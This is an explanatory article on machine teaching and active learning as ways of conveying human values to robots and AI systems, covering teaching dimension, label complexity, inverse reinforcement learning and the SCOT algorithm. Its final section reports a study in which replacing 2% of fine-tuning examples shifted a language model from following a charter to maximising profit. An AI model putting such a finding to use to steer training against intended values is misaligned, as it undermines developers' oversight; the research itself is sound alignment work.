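# Machine teaching and active learning as ways of transmitting human values

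## Two ways of passing on a goal

Machine teaching and active learning are two branches of machine learning, the study of programs that improve from data. In both, a machine uses examples to learn something a person knows, called the target. The person picks the examples in machine teaching, while in active learning the machine picks them, usually as questions for the person to answer. Researchers first studied both on simple yes-or-no sorting tasks, where the target is the correct sorting rule. They later applied them to the harder task of learning what a person wants, where the target is the person's values.

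### A robot that clears up

A household robot that has to learn what it may throw away can rely only partly on general knowledge. An apple core is waste in nearly every home, but an old train ticket may be rubbish to one person and a keepsake to another. *TidyBot* (2023), a study of robots that tidy with the help of a language model, faults several earlier systems for predicting where people in general put things, because people differ too much for one plan to suit everybody. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists who owns each object and which objects carry emotional value among the things a robot would need to learn about a particular household. Some current tests avoid this difficulty. In the room-tidying task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the robot starts with a "household memory" that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste, though somebody still has to put those rules into the memory.

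Suppose the owner's one rule for paper receipts is to throw them away once they are six months old. The robot knows that there is an age limit and that it is a whole number of months, no more than twelve, but not which number.

The robot could watch its owner clear her desk as usual. If she bins a ten-month-old receipt and puts a two-month-old one back, the limit must be somewhere from three to ten months. To narrow that range, the robot has to wait until she comes to a receipt between two and ten months old.

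Or the owner could pick the cases. She can show where the cutoff is with just two, by taking out a five-month-old receipt and saying "keep", then a six-month-old one and saying "throw away".

If the robot picks, it might first hold up a six-month-old receipt, because either answer rules out half of the twelve possible limits. It doesn't have to wait for the desk, but it does have to search for a boundary that the owner could have shown it at once.

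*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point with the example of a person making coffee while a robot watches. Making the cup efficiently is a bad way to teach the robot. It would be better for the person to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, while the robot asks what the button with the steam symbol does. Both sides then choose what the robot learns about, an arrangement known as mixed initiative.

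### Who selects, and what kind of signal

Who selects the case and what form the information takes are separate questions, but people often conflate them. Either the teacher or the learner can select any kind of signal, although "teaching" suggests demonstrations and "active learning" suggests a machine requesting labels.

| Kind of signal | The owner selects | The robot selects |
|---|---|---|
| Label | She holds up a receipt and says "throw away" | It holds up a receipt and asks whether it may go |
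| Demonstration | She chooses a messy shelf and clears it while the robot watches | It points to a shelf and asks her to clear it |
| Comparison | She remarks that yesterday's clearing was better than today's | It describes two ways of clearing the desk and asks which she prefers |
| Correction | She catches its arm on the way to the bin | It pauses over the bin so that she can redirect it |
| Sentence | She says "never throw away anything handwritten" | It asks what makes a letter worth keeping |

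*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats whether a person volunteers feedback or responds to a request as a separate dimension from whether the feedback evaluates, instructs or describes. The separation matters because a machine should interpret volunteered and requested feedback differently. The system chooses the cases it asks about by a known procedure, but when a person volunteers feedback, their choice of case also carries information. A volunteered thumbs-down probably marks a stronger reaction than a requested one, and silence from somebody who could have objected may amount to consent.

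*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these signals as choices from a set of options, where each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the things the person could have done. A person who hits the off switch has chosen a robot that stands still over one that carries on. If the robot is wrong about which options the person had, it will draw the wrong conclusion from their choice.

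Still, the type of feedback also matters, apart from who selects it. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied only the type of feedback and drew it at random, so neither a teacher nor a learner selected it. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible goals the most and emergency stops the least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down more than demonstrations did. A trial that compares a teacher's demonstrations with a learner's yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence about who should select, because it changes both the selector and the type of feedback.

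In real systems, the person and the machine often each make some of the selections. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of methods in which people correct a machine's outlining of objects, describes a system that proposes a view while the person decides where in it to mark. The review recommends asking who makes each choice rather than labelling the whole application "active learning" or "teaching".

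### From examples to beliefs

A learner's hypothesis space contains all the targets it can represent and considers possible. In the receipts example, this space has twelve members, one for each age limit from one month to twelve. The version space contains the hypotheses still consistent with everything the learner has seen. After the robot has watched the owner bin the ten-month-old receipt and keep the two-month-old one, its version space contains eight limits. If the owner's real rule lies outside the hypothesis space (perhaps she keeps receipts for anything still under guarantee), no set of examples will lead the robot to it.

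Version spaces are also sensitive to mistakes. If the owner bins one receipt by accident, the learner may permanently rule out the true rule. Bayesian updating avoids this by giving each hypothesis a probability instead of either keeping it or ruling it out. The learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how likely the new observation would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two rules start out equally probable and the owner's action is three times as likely under one of them, the odds become three to one in favour of that rule.

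### Reward functions, and inferring them from behaviour

Clearing a home takes a series of actions, and some of them are hard to undo. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. As Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, it consists of

- states, such as what lies on the desk and what is in the bin;
- actions, such as binning a paper or filing it;
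- the probability that an action in one state leads to another state (once the refuse lorry has been, no action brings the paper back);
- a reward function, which scores the states;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution over starting states.

A policy tells the robot what to do in each state, for instance "file anything handwritten, bin the rest". Its value is the total discounted reward the robot can expect to collect by following it.

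The reward function represents a person's values in the model. Most work assumes that it is linear in features: R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable properties of the state and w gives each a weight. Suppose an old birthday card on the shelf has one unit of sentimental value and one unit of clutter. Keeping the card scores 2 for an owner with weights of 3 and −1, and −1 for an owner with weights of 0 and −1. Throwing it away scores 0 for both. Brown and Niekum don't consider the linear form a real restriction, because the features can be complicated functions of the state. But the choice of features limits which values the robot can represent. If no feature picks out handwriting, the robot cannot represent an owner who cares about it, whatever the weights.

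Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, assuming the behaviour is roughly optimal. The robot is not meant to adopt the inferred preferences as its own. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that learns how much somebody wants coffee should fetch the coffee, not start wanting it. Behaviour also never identifies a single reward function. For example, doubling all the weights does not change which actions are best.

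People also slip, so many IRL methods assume a noisily rational person, one who usually picks good actions and sometimes worse ones. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the sum runs over every action b the person could have taken. β measures how reliable the person is. When β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

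In the birthday card example, with β = 1 and a decision that has no further consequences, the owner for whom keeping the card scores 2 would bin it with a probability of about 0.12, and the owner for whom keeping it scores −1 would do so with a probability of about 0.73. A robot that initially gives the two descriptions equal probability should, after seeing the card binned, lower its probability for the sentimental owner from 50% to about 14%. It should not rule her out, because sentimental people sometimes throw away the wrong thing. Jeon and colleagues show that as β grows without limit, each choice becomes a strict constraint, and reward functions that conflict with it are eliminated, just as hypotheses are eliminated from a version space.

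### What one reward function leaves out

All this treats "values" as one fixed reward function that the person knows and the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build that assumption into their definitions, where the reward parameters are static and only the human observes them. This simplification makes the mathematics possible, but it leaves out much of what human values involve.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes what is lost when a goal is reduced to a numerical reward. A single score ranks every pair of outcomes, but people sometimes cannot say which of two options is better, or even that they are equally good. The paper gives the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. Rewards that add up moment by moment are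 also poorly suited to things that stretch over time, like keeping a promise, unless the state records the promise. A weight also leaves out the reasons behind it. If the owner keeps her sister's letters out of loyalty, that reason also bears on what to do with her sister's scarf, but a weight attached only to letters gives no guidance about the scarf.

The noisily rational model also assumes the wrong kind of noise. Tan and colleagues point to decades of psychology showing that people depart from optimal choice in systematic ways, such as loss aversion. If an owner keeps things mainly because losing anything feels bad, the robot could infer that the owner treasures all of it. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. An owner would probably do that with receipts, but might not with a dead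 parent's letters.

"Known to the person" also covers several situations. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who knows exactly which information they want from a set of web pages and can point to excellent examples of it, but could not write a model that extracts it. That person can still teach by example. Teaching is harder when people are still finding out what they value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimate of their own reward function approaches the true one over time, so their choices become a better guide to it in the long run. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function may not exist where judgements are subjective and inconsistent, as in matters of taste. The theory of both regimes still starts from a fixed and known reward function, but later sections relax that assumption.

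### Where the two ideas come from

Formal work on learning by asking questions came slightly earlier. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied what a learner can find out with different types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks about one case ("may this receipt go?"). In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule and asks for a counterexample if the rule is wrong. The person is an oracle, who answers these queries and chooses nothing except perhaps the counterexample.

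In *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1990; journal version 1991), Shinohara and Miyano called a class of concepts teachable if a small set of well-chosen examples leads every consistent learner to the right concept. The teacher's job is to choose that set, which they named a key. Working independently, Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992; journal version 1995), measured the difficulty of teaching by the number of examples a teacher must reveal, which they called the teaching dimension. A teacher and a learner could agree beforehand that a blue receipt means "six months" and a green one "seven", and a single example would then convey any rule. Goldman and Kearns ruled this out by requiring the examples to work on any learner whose conclusions fit the labels.

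The name "machine teaching" took hold later. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, presented it as the inverse of machine learning. A learning algorithm takes data and produces a model, while a machine teacher starts from the model and the algorithm and looks for the best data. The teacher may need to teach through data because it cannot always hand the model over directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who knows how to classify rocks but cannot transfer that knowledge straight into a student's head, and so has to pick good samples. A robot's owner is in much the same position, knowing the goal but unable to transfer it directly to the robot.

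Researchers then applied both ideas to value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's actions serve the values of the people around it. By 2009, there were IRL learners that asked for demonstrations, and in 2012 Cakmak and Lopes studied how to choose informative demonstrations for IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the two approaches in a cooperative game, where the best strategy can include the human teaching and the robot actively learning. Brown and Niekum treated teaching a reward function as a machine teaching problem, where the goal is to find the smallest set of demonstrations that leads the learner to a policy that does well enough under the teacher's reward function. They also used the size of this set as a lower bound on the number of queries an active learner needs.

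## How many examples each way needs

Brown and Niekum's lower bound is one case of a more general result. On any sorting task, a teacher who chooses examples well needs no more of them than a learner who asks questions. The proof is short, but it depends on the definition of successful teaching and on several assumptions about the teacher.

### Teaching sets and label complexity

A labelled example is a case together with its correct answer, such as "five-month-old receipt, keep". Let H be the hypothesis space and VS(D) the version space that remains once the learner has seen a set D of labelled examples. D is a teaching set for the target f* if f* is the only hypothesis left in VS(D). The teaching dimension of f*, written TD(f*), is the size of its smallest teaching set. For a whole hypothesis space, Goldman and Kearns take the target that is hardest to teach:

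TD(H) = max over f in H of TD(f)

In the receipts example, most age limits have a teaching dimension of 2, because the owner has to show the oldest receipt she would keep and the youngest she would throw away. The two extreme limits need only one example each. If she throws away a one-month-old receipt, for instance, only the lowest limit fits. The teaching dimension of the whole space is therefore 2.

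If the limit can be any point on a continuous line, no finite set of examples can teach it exactly, because infinitely many limits fit between any two different points. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite hypothesis space in which no target has a finite teaching set, although by one standard measure the space is as simple as the space of age limits. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) therefore allows a tolerance ε. An ε-teaching set leaves only hypotheses that are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the cases the learner will meet, and TD(ε) is the size of the smallest such set.

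The corresponding quantity for a learner that asks questions is its label complexity, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the number of times the learner queries the labeler. Finding a good hypothesis can take far fewer labels than verifying that it is good (Hanneke, *Activized Learning*, 2011). A robot that guesses "six months" before asking anything is right if the owner's limit happens to be six months, but it has not ruled out any other limit. AL(ε) here includes verification, so it is the number of answers an active learner needs before every hypothesis left in its version space is within ε of the target.

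### Why the best teacher never needs more

Take any target f* and any active learner that succeeds on it.

1. The learner asks about n cases and receives the correct answer to each. Call these cases and answers D.
2. When the learner stops, every hypothesis in VS(D) is within ε of f*. By definition, D is an ε-teaching set.
3. TD(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-teaching set, so it is at most n.

A teacher never needs more examples than an active learner needs queries (TD ≤ AL). At worst, the teacher can present the questions the learner would have asked, along with their answers. The teacher can often use fewer examples by choosing a different set for each target, while the learner needs a single strategy that works before it knows which target is right. Goldman and Kearns proved the inequality for exact identification, and Suh and colleagues extended it to any tolerance under the name "Fundamental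 Law of Interactive Classifier Training".

The inequality can fail if AL counts only the labels needed to find a good hypothesis. The robot's lucky guess of "six months" used no labels, and an empty set of examples teaches nothing. But suppose a learner guarantees success on every target, and two hypotheses both fit all the answers it has received. Unless it chooses at random, it returns the same guess whichever of them is the target, so that guess must be within ε of both. The two hypotheses are therefore within 2ε of each other, and the learner's questions and answers form a teaching set for a tolerance of 2ε.

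### A price limit

Suh and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps somebody buy a car. Prices run from $10,000 to $30,000 in whole dollars. The robot knows that the buyer accepts every price up to some limit, but doesn't know that the limit is $19,000.

The buyer can teach this with two examples: $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not.

A robot that asks questions does best by binary search, asking each time about a price near the middle of the remaining range. It might ask about $20,000 (no), $15,000 (yes), $17,500 (yes), $18,750 (yes) and $19,375 (no). These five answers reduce the 20,001 possible limits to 625. Nine more questions settle the limit, for a total of 14. No other strategy would do much better, because 14 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^14 = 16,384 possibilities, so some limits need a fifteenth question.

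The gap comes from what each side knows when it picks a case. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in an answer that halves the possibilities. If a "yes" would leave a share m of the possibilities and a "no" would leave the rest, the learner can expect to gain

−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

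bits from the question. This is never more than one, and it equals one only when the question splits the possibilities evenly. A teacher who knows the target does not face this ceiling. If all the limits start out equally likely, "$19,000 is acceptable" is worth only 0.86 bits, but "$19,001 is not" then cuts 11,001 possible limits to one, which is worth 13.4 bits. The robot could have asked about $19,001 at that point too. It would have had one chance in 11,001 of hearing "no", so it could have expected to gain only about 0.001 bits.

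The gap widens as the allowed error, ε, shrinks. On a continuous scale, the teacher places one example just below the limit and one just above it, so two examples are enough however small ε is (TD(ε) = 2). Binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) questions, and a learner that receives random examples needs about 1/ε. For an error of one in a thousand, Zhu and colleagues put the numbers at two chosen examples, about 10 questions and about 1,000 random examples. For an error of one in a million, the numbers would be two chosen examples, about 20 questions and about a million random examples.

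### A price range, and the search for a first "yes"

In Suh and colleagues' second task, prices run from $500 to $1,500 and the buyer accepts only those from $1,260 to $1,360. A teacher can convey this range with four examples, but no fewer: $1,260 and $1,360 as acceptable prices, and $1,259 and $1,361 as unacceptable ones. If the teacher gave only one acceptable price, a range containing just that price would still fit, and each edge needs its own unacceptable example.

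The robot needs 26 questions, 14 of them to find its first acceptable price. Suh and colleagues call this phase blind search. Until it gets a "yes", the robot can do no better than try prices on an ever finer grid. It begins with the midpoint, $1,000, then tries $750 and $1,250, and then $625, $875, $1,125 and $1,375. All seven answers are "no", although $1,250 and $1,375 only just miss the range. On the next, finer grid, the seventh price is about $1,312, which gives the first "yes" on the fourteenth question. Each edge of the range now lies in a gap of about $62, and the robot finds each one with a six-question binary search.

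If the range covers a fraction w of the scale, blind search takes at most 2/max(w, ε) questions, which is 20 here. As w shrinks towards ε, this bound rises towards 2/ε, and asking questions loses its advantage over random examples. If the buyer accepted only one exact price, the robot might have to ask about nearly all of the thousand or so prices, while the buyer could teach it with three examples: the price itself and its two neighbours.

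Better questions don't remove this limit. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider a learner that may ask about any case it can think of. If exactly one case in n is positive, this learner still needs a number of questions proportional to n in the worst case. They also construct a family of classifiers for which a teacher can settle the labels of any finite set of cases with two well-chosen examples, but a learner that has to ask needs a number of questions that grows as a power of 1/ε.

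Extra features greatly increase the number of questions blind search can take, but add few examples to teaching. Suppose the buyer has an acceptable range for each of d features, such as price, age and mileage. Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2d examples are enough to teach these ranges. Blind search can take up to 2/w^d questions, where w is the width of the narrowest range as a fraction of the scale. With three features and ranges that each cover a tenth of the scale, teaching takes eight examples and blind search can take as many as 2,000 questions. Much of the difference comes from a single example, because once the buyer names one acceptable car, the robot no longer has to search blindly for one.

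Rules that combine yes-or-no conditions, such as "throw it away if it is printed, unsigned and already paid", behave similarly. For rules built from six features, *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) gives a maximum of seven examples for the best teacher and 10 to 64 questions for the learner. The upper end of that range is close to the real worst case. A rule that fixes all six features accepts only one of the 64 possible combinations, so the robot may have to ask about 63 of them. The owner can teach the same rule by showing the accepted combination and six others that each differ from it in one feature.

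### When choosing the examples gains little

Some targets take as many examples to teach as they take questions to learn. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, describe a hypothesis space in which either exactly one item is positive or none is. Suppose a box holds 50 letters and the robot knows that at most one of them must be kept. If there is one to keep, the owner can point to it, and one example is enough. If there is none, she has to label all 50, because any letter she leaves out could be the one to keep. The robot would also need 50 questions to learn this by asking.

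Goldman and Kearns show that no hypothesis space has a teaching dimension larger than its number of hypotheses minus one. The box of letters, with 51 hypotheses and a teaching dimension of 50, reaches that maximum. Yet removing one hypothesis changes the result completely. If the robot knows that exactly one letter must stay, a single example always suffices, while a questioning robot may need 49 answers. (A learner that expected a helpful teacher could also infer from a single "this may go" that no letter has to stay.)

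This example also helps to explain blind search. A robot that gets only "no" answers collects the same examples a buyer would need to show that she accepts no price at all. If the hypothesis space includes that possibility, she would need about as many examples to teach it as the robot would need questions to establish it.

There is also a limit on how many examples teaching can save compared with active learning. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains the extended teaching dimension, which Hegedüs introduced in 1995. It is the number of well-chosen labels needed to leave at most one hypothesis, even when the labels come from a rule outside the hypothesis space. Wang and Dughmi describe how a learner can use this to choose its questions. The learner predicts each answer by a majority vote of the remaining hypotheses, then asks about a small set of cases that would leave at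 most one hypothesis if every prediction were right. If any prediction is wrong, the answer rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses; otherwise, the learner has finished. The number of questions is therefore at most about the extended teaching dimension multiplied by log₂ of the number of hypotheses. For the price limit, that is at most about 30 questions, roughly twice what binary search needs.

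The saving can also be modest when the target is a reward function. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated a robot that learned the weights of 10 to 30 features from pairs of options, each labeled with the better option. An ideal teacher, who knew both the weights and the robot's exact beliefs, needed about 0.8 pairs per feature to reach a set level of accuracy. A robot that chose its own pairs needed about 1.6. Teaching halved the number of pairs, which is useful but a much smaller saving than the drop from 14 to two in the car example.

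Teaching can take more examples than asking if the teacher has fewer cases to choose from. Suppose the robot sorts objects by a weighted score of two features. If the owner can only use the n objects in her house, Wang and Dughmi's results imply that she may have to label all of them. A robot that can also ask about imaginary objects needs only on the order of log n questions. The proof that TD ≤ AL assumes the teacher can use every case the learner could ask about, so it does not apply here.

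### A poor teacher has no upper limit

TD assumes the best possible teacher, but there is no limit on how badly a person can choose examples. Suh and colleagues describe a teacher whose every example is truthful but who never conveys the target. In the car example, she would call $19,000 acceptable, then $14,500, then $12,250, each time moving halfway towards $10,000. Only the first example rules anything out, so every limit from $19,000 to $30,000 remains possible however long she continues. A teacher can also stop too early because she believes the robot has understood.

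The questioning robot needs at most 15 questions, whoever answers, as long as the answers are correct. Teaching with human-chosen examples can therefore take fewer examples than the robot would need questions in the best case, but more in the worst case. If the person begins and the robot takes over after TD examples, the total is at most TD + AL, a bound Suh and colleagues also tested on people.

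### Four premises

TD ≤ AL is a mathematical fact about the smallest teaching set. Concluding from it that people should choose the examples also requires four premises about the people and the machines.

1. **The teacher knows the target.** She must be able to tell which cases lie on either side of the boundary before anybody asks her. A buyer who has never settled on a limit can't pick out $19,000 and $19,001.

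2. **The teacher knows the learner's hypothesis space and way of learning, and the target lies in that space.** The two examples that teach a price limit do not teach a price range, because they leave the lower edge open. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that the classic theory covers only learners that keep every hypothesis consistent with the examples and discard the rest. Other learners may need different examples. Zhu and colleagues give the case of a learner that estimates the slope of a line but shrinks its estimates towards zero. If the true slope is 2, an accurate example can leave such a learner with a slope of 1, and the teacher has to exaggerate the example to get the right result.

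3. **The teacher can find the best set, and an item costs the same whoever picks it.** Each example rules out some of the wrong hypotheses, and the teacher needs the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Repeatedly taking the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses gives a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor. Counting examples also ignores effort. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that thinking up a useful case may be harder than answering a question about one.

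4. **The answers do not depend on who picks the question.** The proof takes the learner's questions and answers and treats them as examples the teacher could have given. That works only if the person would label each case in the same way whether she had chosen it herself or the robot had asked her about it.

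## Teaching a reward function with chosen demonstrations

When the target is a reward function, the usual example is a demonstration: the teacher picks a starting point and acts well from there. Brown and Niekum state the teacher's task as an optimisation problem. Let w* be the owner's true weights and D a set of demonstrations. The robot applies IRL to D, arrives at its own weights ŵ and follows the policy that is best under them. The owner wants to

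minimise |D|, subject to Loss(w*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D).

The loss is w* · (μ* − μ̂), where w* is the owner's reward weights, μ* is the expected discounted total of each feature under the owner's best policy, and μ̂ is the same totals under the robot's policy. This is the reward, by the owner's weights, that she loses when the robot acts on what it has learned. |D| can be the number of whole demonstrations or of single state-action pairs, each a situation and the action the owner took in it.

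The condition concerns the robot's behaviour, not its weights, because behaviour never identifies a single reward function. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits anything the owner does, because it makes all policies equally good.

### The behavioural equivalence class

The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 how to write it as a list of inequalities. Take a state s, the action a that the policy chooses there and some other action b. Let μ(s, a) be the feature totals the robot can expect if it takes a and then follows the policy. Action a is at least as good as b exactly when

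w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

If each possible set of weights is a point in space, this inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, a region called a half-space. The behavioural equivalence class is the intersection of the half-spaces for all states and all alternative actions.

A demonstration supplies only the half-spaces for the states it passes through, so the region it leaves, called the robot's version space, is usually larger than the behavioural equivalence class of the owner's policy. Teaching is complete when the version space has shrunk to that class.

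Brown and Niekum's smallest example is a grid of six cells, one of them grey. Suppose the grey cell is a rug that the owner wants the robot to keep off, and the robot has to reach the top left corner to finish its task.

| Corner (goal) | Rug | Floor (start A) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor (start B) | Floor |

Every white cell, including the corner, has the weight w₀ and the rug has the weight w₁. The discount factor γ is 0.9. From A, the owner's policy avoids the rug and goes round through the three cells of the bottom row. This detour is at least as good as the direct route when

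w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀,

which simplifies to w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ = 2.539w₀. The only other inequality that matters is w₀ ≤ 0, because a robot that earned something for each floor cell would linger instead of finishing. In other words, if a floor cell costs 1, the rug costs at least 2.539.

Suppose the owner starts her demonstration at B and goes left, then up. The route over the rug would have been just as long, so her choice shows only that the rug costs at least as much as the floor. A robot that assumed equal costs would drive straight over the rug from A. The loss on that trip is about 0.4 if the rug costs 3, and about 6.7 if it costs 10.

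A demonstration that starts at A leaves exactly the region that the whole policy would leave. This one demonstration is a teaching set.

Brown and Niekum state that any weights in this region give zero loss, except those that score every state the same. The claim also needs an exception for weights on the region's edge. Weights of 0 for the floor and −1 for the rug satisfy both inequalities, but they give a robot no reason to go to the corner, because wandering around off the rug scores just as well.

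### Minimising the volume of possible weights

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) proposed the first method for choosing such demonstrations. It measures the robot's uncertainty by the volume of the region that remains. To estimate this volume, the method limits each weight to a fixed range, draws many random sets of weights and calculates the share that lies in every half-space so far. It then finds the starting point whose demonstration would reduce that share the most, adds that demonstration and repeats until the share falls below a threshold.

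The demonstrations it picks make intuitive sense. On a map with two kinds of terrain, one penalized much more heavily than the other, it chose a single demonstration that began where the long route over the less penalized terrain was only just worth taking. A learner that saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do similarly well on two of the four test tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

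But volume is a poor substitute for loss, because a small region can still contain weights that lead to bad behaviour, and the right threshold differs from one environment to the next. Brown and Niekum also found that ties can make the method stop far too early. Suppose the robot can pass a table over tiles on one side or floorboards on the other, and the owner demonstrates both routes as equally good. The weights for tiles and boards must then be equal, so the remaining possibilities lie on a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights for tiles, boards and rug. A plane has no volume, so the estimated uncertainty falls to zero and the method stops, although the robot has learned nothing about the rug.

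### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for a few demonstrations that together account for every half-space. It does not use volumes.

1. Compute the best policy under the true reward, and the feature totals μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Write down the half-spaces that define the policy's behavioural equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones. The algorithm drops each inequality in turn and checks, by linear programming, whether the others still imply it.
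4. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting state, and note which of the remaining half-spaces it establishes.
5. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

In the six-cell grid, step 3 leaves two half-spaces, w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The demonstration from A establishes both and the one from B establishes only the first, so SCOT picks A and stops. It doesn't need to run IRL on a candidate set to see what the robot would learn.

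Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair.

| How the pairs were chosen | Pairs | Policy loss | States with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| At random from the best policy | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | None |

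The volume method used half as many pairs as SCOT because it stopped before it had taught the task. With fewer samples, it stopped even earlier and did worse. When Brown and Niekum skipped step 3 and left the redundant half-spaces in, SCOT chose about 67 pairs instead of 17, with no real gain in accuracy.

The randomly chosen sets of pairs were almost the same size as SCOT's, although Brown and Niekum conclude that SCOT greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. SCOT did improve accuracy. A robot taught with random pairs chose a wrong action in one state out of ten, though most of these mistakes must have been minor, since the average loss was only 0.015.

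### What the guarantee covers

Teaching the whole policy requires demonstrations that establish every half-space. SCOT's greedy selection (step 5) guarantees only that their number is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, as for set cover in general. With 30 half-spaces, this factor is about four. Brown and Niekum call SCOT a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest set of demonstrations, but that figure, about 0.63, applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed. For example, if the owner has the patience for only five demonstrations and picks them greedily, they will establish at least 63% as many half-spaces as the best five could.

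A small example shows that the stronger claim doesn't follow. Suppose a policy has 30 half-spaces, and two demonstrations establish a different 15 each. Four other demonstrations establish 16, 8, 4 and 2 of the half-spaces, with no overlap among them, and each draws equally on the two groups of 15. The greedy rule first picks the demonstration that establishes 16. Each of the original two would then add only 7, so the rule picks the one that adds 8, and for the same reason it goes on to pick those that add 4 and 2. It therefore uses four demonstrations when two would be enough. Real environments may seldom produce such a pattern, but Brown and Niekum's proof doesn't exclude it.

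Cakmak and Lopes use the same figure for their own method, where it is appropriate. With a fixed number of demonstrations, greedy selection rules out at least 63% of the volume that the best selection could rule out.

Brown and Niekum use the size of SCOT's set as a benchmark for learners that ask questions, but a greedy set can be larger than the smallest one, so its size only estimates the lower bound on the number of questions. The guarantee also assumes that the owner demonstrates without error, that the robot treats each demonstration as a strict constraint and that both use the same features.

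### Two owners who agree until the room changes

Even a perfect teaching set guarantees good behaviour only in the environment where the owner taught. If two owners both give a floor cell a weight of −1, but one gives the rug −3 and the other gives it −10, both satisfy w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, so they would act identically from every cell of the six-cell room. The robot couldn't learn from any demonstration there which owner it works for, but the difference doesn't affect how it should act in that room.

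Now add a third row to the room and put a table on its middle cell. The detour from A passes through five cells instead of three, and it is worth taking only if the rug costs at least

1 + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ = 3.786

times as much as a floor cell. The first owner would now cross the rug and the second would still go round. A robot that has settled on −3 but works for the second owner drives over her rug, at a loss of about 5.6.

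The second owner can correct this by demonstrating the detour in the new room, which raises the rug's minimum penalty from 2.539 to 3.786. More detours can only raise that minimum, so for the robot to learn when crossing is acceptable, someone has to demonstrate an acceptable crossing. A teacher who wants a reward function to carry over to new places therefore has to consider which places those will be, and choose demonstrations that distinguish between reward functions that would produce different behavior there.

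### Ambiguous examples for language models

The developers of language models face this problem on a large scale. They first train a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Some add a stage in between, called midtraining, in which they train the model on documents that describe its intended values. Nobody can write out the half-spaces for such a model, so developers compare sets of examples by training a model on each set and testing it in situations the examples don't cover.

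In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test for language models similar to the rug problem. In their fictional shipping office, a model assigns crews to trading runs. It can follow a charter with rules about qualifications and fair turns, or maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew. The team fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested them on cases where the motives led to different choices.

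These examples were consistent with both motives, so the midtraining documents determined which one the model followed. A model trained on documents about charter-following dispatchers followed the charter in 90% of the test cases, while one trained on documents about profit-maximising dispatchers maximised profit in 92%. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that showed the profitable choice where the two motives conflicted. After this change, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time.

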